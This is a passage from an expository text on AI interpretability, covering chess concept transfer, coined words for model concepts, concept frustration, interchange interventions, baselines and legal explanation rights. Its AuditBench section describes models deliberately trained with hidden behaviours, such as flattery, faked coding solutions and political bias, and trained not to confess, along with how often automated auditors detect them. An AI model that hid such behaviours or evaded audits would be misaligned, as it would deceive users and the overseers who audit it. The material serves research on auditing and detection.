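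One test disguised noughts and crosses as another game so that participants would not simply play from memory. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. All participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. All participants saw the right answers during training, but only one of the two groups also saw explanations in words and pictures, which were generated from rules that a program had learned.

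One of those rules covers positions that a player can win in two moves. The player should move so that they have two *pairs* and their opponent has none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player doesn't have to work through every reply.

Ai and colleagues expected explanations to help only within a *cognitive window* with two limits. The first concerns how many possible rules a learner must search through. If rules have *n* clauses built from *m* templates and *p* basic concepts, with up to *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible rules is

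(*m* × *p*<sup>1+*j*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With two templates, three concepts and two conditions, one clause allows 2 × 3³ = 54 possibilities and three clauses allow 157,464. A rule also brings no benefit if applying it takes as much work as solving the position from scratch.

The results supported both limits. Compared with people who had studied alone, people did significantly better with explanations inside the window and significantly worse with explanations outside it. Ai and colleagues conclude that only short, easily applied rules can help. The café's long description might therefore fit the feature well and still make the staff worse at sorting crockery.

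*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title as Muggleton's, found that even fluent explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

The most thorough attempt to teach people a model's unnamed concepts comes from chess, where people have named ideas for centuries and programs now play far better than any person. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

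In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for human concepts in the network. Conventional chess programs already contain code that scores concepts such as king safety, so the team didn't need people to label positions. They took concepts from one such program, Stockfish 8, and wrote code for 116 more. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to every layer at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

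Probes could read many of the concepts at least partly, typically from about training step 32,000 of one million. They did much worse on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made these concepts easier to read.

To find out which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the researchers fitted a simple surrogate,

*v̂* = tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*),

where *c* lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has than the other. After 128,000 steps, the weights in *w* had settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. By contrast, probes could read a concept called "imbalance" from the early layers, but it had almost no weight in a similar surrogate built from broader concepts.

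Other findings suggested that AlphaZero's concepts differed from those of human chess. Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to recover from AlphaZero's activations late in training. When the researchers split the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their procedure had five steps:

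1. *Choose the layers.* They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 and human games 7,857. A second late layer showed a similar gap.
2. *Choose the positions.* They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that explain such positions probably emerged late in training.
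3. *Extract a direction.* For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible along which the activations of the preferred line always scored higher.
4. *Test whether the concept is teachable.* They collected other positions in which *v* separated good lines from bad ones. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.
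5. *Test whether it is new.* They rebuilt *v* from the main directions in human games and again from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error.

To illustrate step 3, suppose each activation is a list of two numbers. The preferred line has the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1) after its first two moves, and a worse line has (1, 1) and (1, 2). The direction *v* = (1, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the worse one, so it separates them at both moves using only the first number in each list.

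In step 4, the student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This step's filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both. The novelty filter compares concepts only with games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use could still count as new.

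The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

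| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. It rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. It did make this comparison for its artificial students, which learned less from random positions than from positions that illustrated the concept. Without a control group for the grandmasters, it is unclear whether they learned the particular concepts or just became more willing to consider strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this strong look for such moves anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty,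 which matters because there were only four per concept. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it does not meet Michie's highest standard, which requires a comparison with people who study without the machine's help.

One of the concepts is hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

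The researchers describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims. That description would fit many chess games, and they admit it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. In Michie's terms, the grandmaster may have learned something from AlphaZero that had not first been stated in symbols.

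### Coining words for people and machines

Examples worked for world champions with time to study them, but people also need to refer to a concept in conversation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn.

Some argue that familiar words encourage researchers to see human ideas in a model. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. If researchers had called the neuron's concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, the name would have reminded them that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

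Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may exist for any concept, but they point out how awkward life would be without the word "house". People can also combine a short word with others, as in "houseboat".

Their method teaches a new word to a language model in three steps:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers (its *embedding*).
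2. Put the new word into ordinary prompts, and pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.
3. Adjust only the new embedding until the preferred responses become more likely than the rejected ones.

All the model's other weights stay as they were, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt leaves out the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model. In their first experiment, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 400–600 words". Gemma never met the length requirement on the test prompts when the instruction used "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word.

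The second word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

The third experiment tried to convey one of the model's concepts to humans. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word, "good<sub>M</sub>", on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, an "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" response was an effusive recipe, while an "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" one was a refusal that warned of hazardous ingredients. The phrase "not good<sub>M</sub>" did not appear when the word was trained, so the word could combine with ordinary language. Its effect was modest, however.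 On average, Gemma rated "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" responses 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" responses 3.2.

All three experiments show that a new word can change what a model writes. None of them tested whether a person who learns "good<sub>M</sub>" can predict Gemma's ratings, so Michie's standard is untested here too. A new word also doesn't identify the variable behind an output. Hewitt and colleagues say their proposal does not solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it.

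### Detecting that a concept is missing

People have to notice that a word is missing before they can coin one. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of such gaps in the relations between concepts that people have already named.

They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the two concepts seem to contradict each other.

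To find such contradictions in a model, Parisini and colleagues take the directions of the named concepts from a concept bottleneck model and compare them with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. Let *Z* be the similarity between two named concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to one of the features, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are *frustrated* if

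sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of *Z* = −0.6, and a feature has similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 to them. The product of the feature's similarities is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to *Z*, so the feature frustrates the pair with a strength of 0.35. If the second similarity were +0.5, the product would be −0.35 and there would be no conflict. A pair's score is the strength of its most frustrating feature, and the score for a whole list of concepts is the average over all pairs.

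The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect the task. To find these directions, the researchers train an ordinary classifier on the same activations and calculate how quickly its output changes in each direction. Each input counts in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gives it, so inputs the classifier is unsure about count most. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. With this weighting, the score was significantly higher in simulations of a round Earth than of a flat one. Plain cosine similarity did not distinguish them.

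In 600 artificial data sets, bottleneck models were less accurate when unknown concepts opposed the known ones. An unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the unknown concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones, so the bottleneck models lost accuracy because their list of concepts was incomplete, not because the task was harder.

Parisini and colleagues also tested two real tasks. One was to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using the concepts "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment". These tend to exclude each other, but a third concept, sentiment intensity, rises with both. The other was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two.

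This is a sensible way to find gaps in a list, but the evidence from real data is thin. Both differences only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.0488, from ten training runs per task). The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance, and it already had a name. If the lender in the postcode case got a high score for "income" and "existing debt", it would learn that something was wrong with its list but would still have to work out what the frustrating feature meant. Another autoencoder might also have produced a different feature.

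### Will models converge on human concepts?

How often people will need new words depends on whether more capable models come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that further growth will close whatever gap remains. That view is based on the progress of language models, which could once barely write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that models and humans converge on similar concepts. Language models could have copied their concepts from human text, but AlphaZero had no human games to copy and still arrived at something close to the usual piece values, likely because these concepts help any player win.

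Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once models surpass people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such models do. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it won the game. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a meaningless change to one word of a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, for reasons nobody can follow.

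In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) study a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. But the later layers may instead be choosing a move, after the network has already used the human concepts to evaluate the position. McGrath and colleagues consider this more ordinary explanation for similar patterns in AlphaZero.

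Even copies of AlphaZero can learn to prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different move. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. Separate learners may well agree where a game has one right answer, as with the value of a queen, but there is no reason to expect agreement where several answers work.

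People and AlphaZero also developed their openings differently. AlphaZero began with about 20 equally likely first moves and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven. Nearly all recorded human games before 1800 began with the same move, but by the end of the twentieth century top players used the equivalent of almost four equally likely moves.

The concepts the grandmasters studied suggest that both sides are partly right. Players already knew the individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero combined them in positions where a person would not have thought to use them. Schut and colleagues speculate that people form early habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, people and the model differ partly in when they use the concepts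 they share, and a player can learn when to use them from examples, without a new word.

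## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A feature's label, a fitted formula, a verbaliser's paragraph and a model's own stated reason can all be plausible but wrong. The same procedure can test any of them because it depends only on the claim being tested.

Take a chatbot that declines to explain how betting odds work, although the user never mentioned their age. A verbaliser's description of the conversation refers to a teenager, and an analyst concludes: "The model refused because it took the user for a minor." The analyst can test this in five steps:

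1. Turn the explanation into a claim that could be false. Here it is "If the model had not taken the user for a minor, it would have answered."
2. Write down which results would support the claim and which would refute it. Munigety recommends fixing these criteria before collecting any data.
3. Change the named cause, leave everything else alone, and count the refusals.
4. Make an equally large change that should not matter, and count again.
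5. Repeat the test with the request worded differently.

Answers vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. The analyst therefore collects 500 conversations in which the model refused a question about gambling and the verbaliser mentioned a young user, and divides them at random into five groups. The prediction is that changing the supposed cause will lower refusals by at least 30 percentage points more than the matching control does. With invented counts, the results might be:

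| Change | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Add "I'm 34" to the request | 31 |
| Add "I'm left-handed" to the request | 89 |
| Remove the direction for "the user is a minor" | 38 |
| Make an equally large change along a random direction | 90 |

Adding the age lowers refusals by 58 points more than adding an irrelevant fact. Removing the direction is a more direct test, as it was for the chatbot that seemed to take its user for a doctor. This lowers refusals by 52 points more than the control, a random change, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the claim passes. If the random change had also cut refusals to around 40, the analyst would have learned only that disturbing the activations makes the model refuse less.

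Either the 38 remaining refusals have another cause, or the model holds a second copy of the concept elsewhere. The results therefore support the claim that this assumption accounts for more than half of such refusals, but not yet a claim about the conversation that started the inquiry. To test the explanation there, the analyst has to rerun that conversation many times. If the model refuses in 19 of 20 runs with the random change and in 2 of 20 with the direction removed, the explanation holds for this user too.

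The name given to a direction also needs testing. A direction named "teenager" might actually represent informal spelling, which is common among teenagers. If it is just as strong for adults who write that way, the direction is still a real cause of the model's behavior, but the analyst has named it wrongly.

The last step matters because rewording the prompts weakens some findings more than others. Munigety copied the output of a single component of GPT-2 from one run into another. This restored the model's preference for the right name almost equally well with the original and the reworded prompts (1.02 and 0.96, where 1 is full recovery), but the effects of individual features shrank after the rewording.

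### Swapping a value between two inputs

Removing a variable can show that it matters, but not what the model does with it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter test for step-by-step explanations. The analyst writes the explanation as a small algorithm, guesses where the network stores each intermediate value, and swaps those values between inputs.

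Their example is a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. According to the explanation, it first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at a location *L*, and then adds *z*. The analyst runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6). Then they run (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at *L* with the one from the second input. If the explanation is right, the network should now compute

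(4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

This operation is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact result of every swap. If every possible swap has the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it leaves out detail but represents the causes correctly.

One successful swap is weak evidence, and the choice of inputs matters. In this example, a network that stored *x* + *z* or *y* + *z* at *L* would also answer 12. A different second input separates the three accounts:

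| Value stored at *L* | Result with (4, 5, 6) | Result with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps that give the same output in the network and the algorithm. If 170 of 200 swaps match, the accuracy is 85%.

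Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a hard logic task with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT answered 88% of the questions correctly, and swaps showed that it partly followed the steps of a known logical procedure. A simpler network answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

A network may also spread a value over many neurons. Later versions of the test therefore transform the activation first, usually by rotating it, and swap only some of the resulting numbers. But if the analyst may use any transformation, the test becomes meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some transformation will align any network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. As with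 an overly flexible probe, the transformation itself can compute what the analyst believes the network computes.

Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem, but the test may then miss concepts that the model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. An analyst can at least run the same search on a randomised copy of the network and report both accuracies.

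### Baselines that expose empty methods

Randomised copies can test other methods too. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained and an untrained network, it is not describing what the network learned. This check became widely known in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and, in a second test, trained it on shuffled labels. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, which had looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects in the picture.

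The random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues and the random language models of Heap and colleagues are recent versions of this test for sparse autoencoders. A method that scores well on a random network may still find something in a trained one, but the evidence for that is the difference between the two scores. Heap and colleagues recommend using such baselines routinely.

The most revealing baseline for activation verbalisers is a reader who sees only the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two verbalisers, LIT and Patchscopes, with an ordinary language model that received the text and the question but no activations. The questions, such as which currency a country uses, came from earlier evaluations. With Llama 3.1, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, while the ordinary model scored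 64%. With a second model, Ministral, the ordinary model beat both. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser reads activations.

The team then made up people and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbaliser had never seen these biographies, so it could get the facts only from the target's activations. In one version, each person's details fitted their name. In another, the team shuffled the details among the people, and in a third they invented both the names and the details. The table shows how often each method named the right home country.

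| Facts the target model had learned | Text only | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Countries shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented people and countries | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% is less impressive than it looks because the names in the unshuffled data gave clues to the answers. When shuffling removed those clues, the verbalisers' answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target model had learned, which suggests that the verbalisers were guessing from the names.

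The reverse test also went badly. When Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser but not the target on the invented facts, LIT still gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time.

These results come from models with 8 billion parameters and from older verbalisers than the ones Anthropic built. In a follow-up with a verbaliser that had learned the same kind of facts as the target, a linear probe did no better than LIT overall, so the activations may have held little readable information about these people. Text-only readers and shuffled facts are still easy to add to any evaluation, and without them, a verbaliser's confabulations that happen to be correct can be mistaken for insight.

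### Planting the answer

The invented biographies work as a test because the researchers know what the target model learned. Other tests build a known mechanism or habit into a model, as with the captioned zebra images used to test TCAV, and score explanation methods on whether they recover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark of this kind. It contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, faking solutions to impossible programming problems or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either sample conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

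An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator completed 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
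| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening is fixed, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to activations. Tools that use activations, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, so a method's score depends heavily on how the researchers planted the answer.

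The investigator also did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. For the model that faked solutions, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The features did help with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two tools that need no activations.

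The benchmark is lenient because it allows ten guesses, and a stronger investigator would probably make better use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that habits added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. An investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters users still has not shown that this habit caused the praise in a particular reply.

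### When several explanations pass

When researchers plant an answer in a network, they know which solution to look for, but in an ordinary network several incompatible explanations may pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable in this sense.

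They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build this from simpler steps, for example

(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*),

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*).

If both inputs are 1, both parts of the first formula that compare *A* with *B* are true, while both bracketed parts of the second are false. The formulas therefore describe different computations, although they always give the same final answer.

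The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average each allowed about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 ways altogether, and every one of those ways had an interchange accuracy of 100%.

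The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations would differ for most readers. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that would mean nothing to a loan applicant. The networks are also far simpler than a language model. But the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, and nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks still. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since several may be equally simple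 and a slightly longer one may be right.

Whether this matters depends on what someone plans to do. If two accounts of the lender's model both imply that changing the postcode reverses the refusal, an applicant can rely on either. But an engineer who wants to remove the postcode's influence can't rely on either, because deleting the pathway described in one account may leave another pathway intact. The difference also matters when the accounts disagree about untried inputs. The engineer should then look for an input or a swap on which they disagree, such as (4, 6, 9) for the adding network. If no such test exists, the report should give both accounts, or only the part they share.

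Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which an explanation need only predict and control a model's behaviour. Physics has a precedent for this, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

### How much evidence each use needs

Explanations used only to suggest hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, provided they are easy to check and someone does check them. Barez and colleagues regard a chain of thought that leaves out an internal shortcut as incomplete but still useful once validated, whereas they regard one that conceals a decisive hint as actively misleading. False leads also take up time. Steering the AuditBench models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the investigator did worse with this tool than with no extra tool.

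*Debugging* requires an intervention. If an engineer thinks a model refuses requests because it guesses the user's age wrong, correcting the guess should reduce refusals in new conversations without leading the model to give betting advice to actual children. One successful repair is enough for debugging, even if other explanations remain possible. A monitor needs less, because it only has to detect a problem. GPT-2 could largely do without Munigety's name features, but they still worked well as a warning signal. Assuming that each missed error costs $50, each false alarm costs $0.42, and the error rate is 2%, they cut the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96.

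*Certifying a system* is much harder, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has tested and often asserts that something is absent. The value of a clean audit depends on how often the method finds problems that are there. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden harmful habit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. With the best AuditBench success rate of 58%, the chance that a model has such a habit after a clean audit is

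(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

With the 22% average for the hardest models, it is about 8%, hardly better than before the audit. A certifier should therefore ask for a method's detection rate on planted problems like the ones the certifier is concerned about, and for tests that don't depend on any explanation.

A *person affected by a decision* needs an account that is true of their own case and can help them contest the decision. European law now addresses this directly. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, concerns an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the referring Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer indicated very good credit,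 although the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

The Court ruled that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the organisation believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

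The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, though the Court did not prescribe a way to test this. The lender's letter about low income would fail this standard, however reasonable it sounds. "We would have approved the same application from across the river" is the kind of statement the Court had in mind, and the lender can check it by running the application again with a postcode from across the river. The lender need not list hundreds of concepts, which few people could use. The applicant would still need to know that only the postcode was changed, and a general gain in simulatability across other customers would not show her that.
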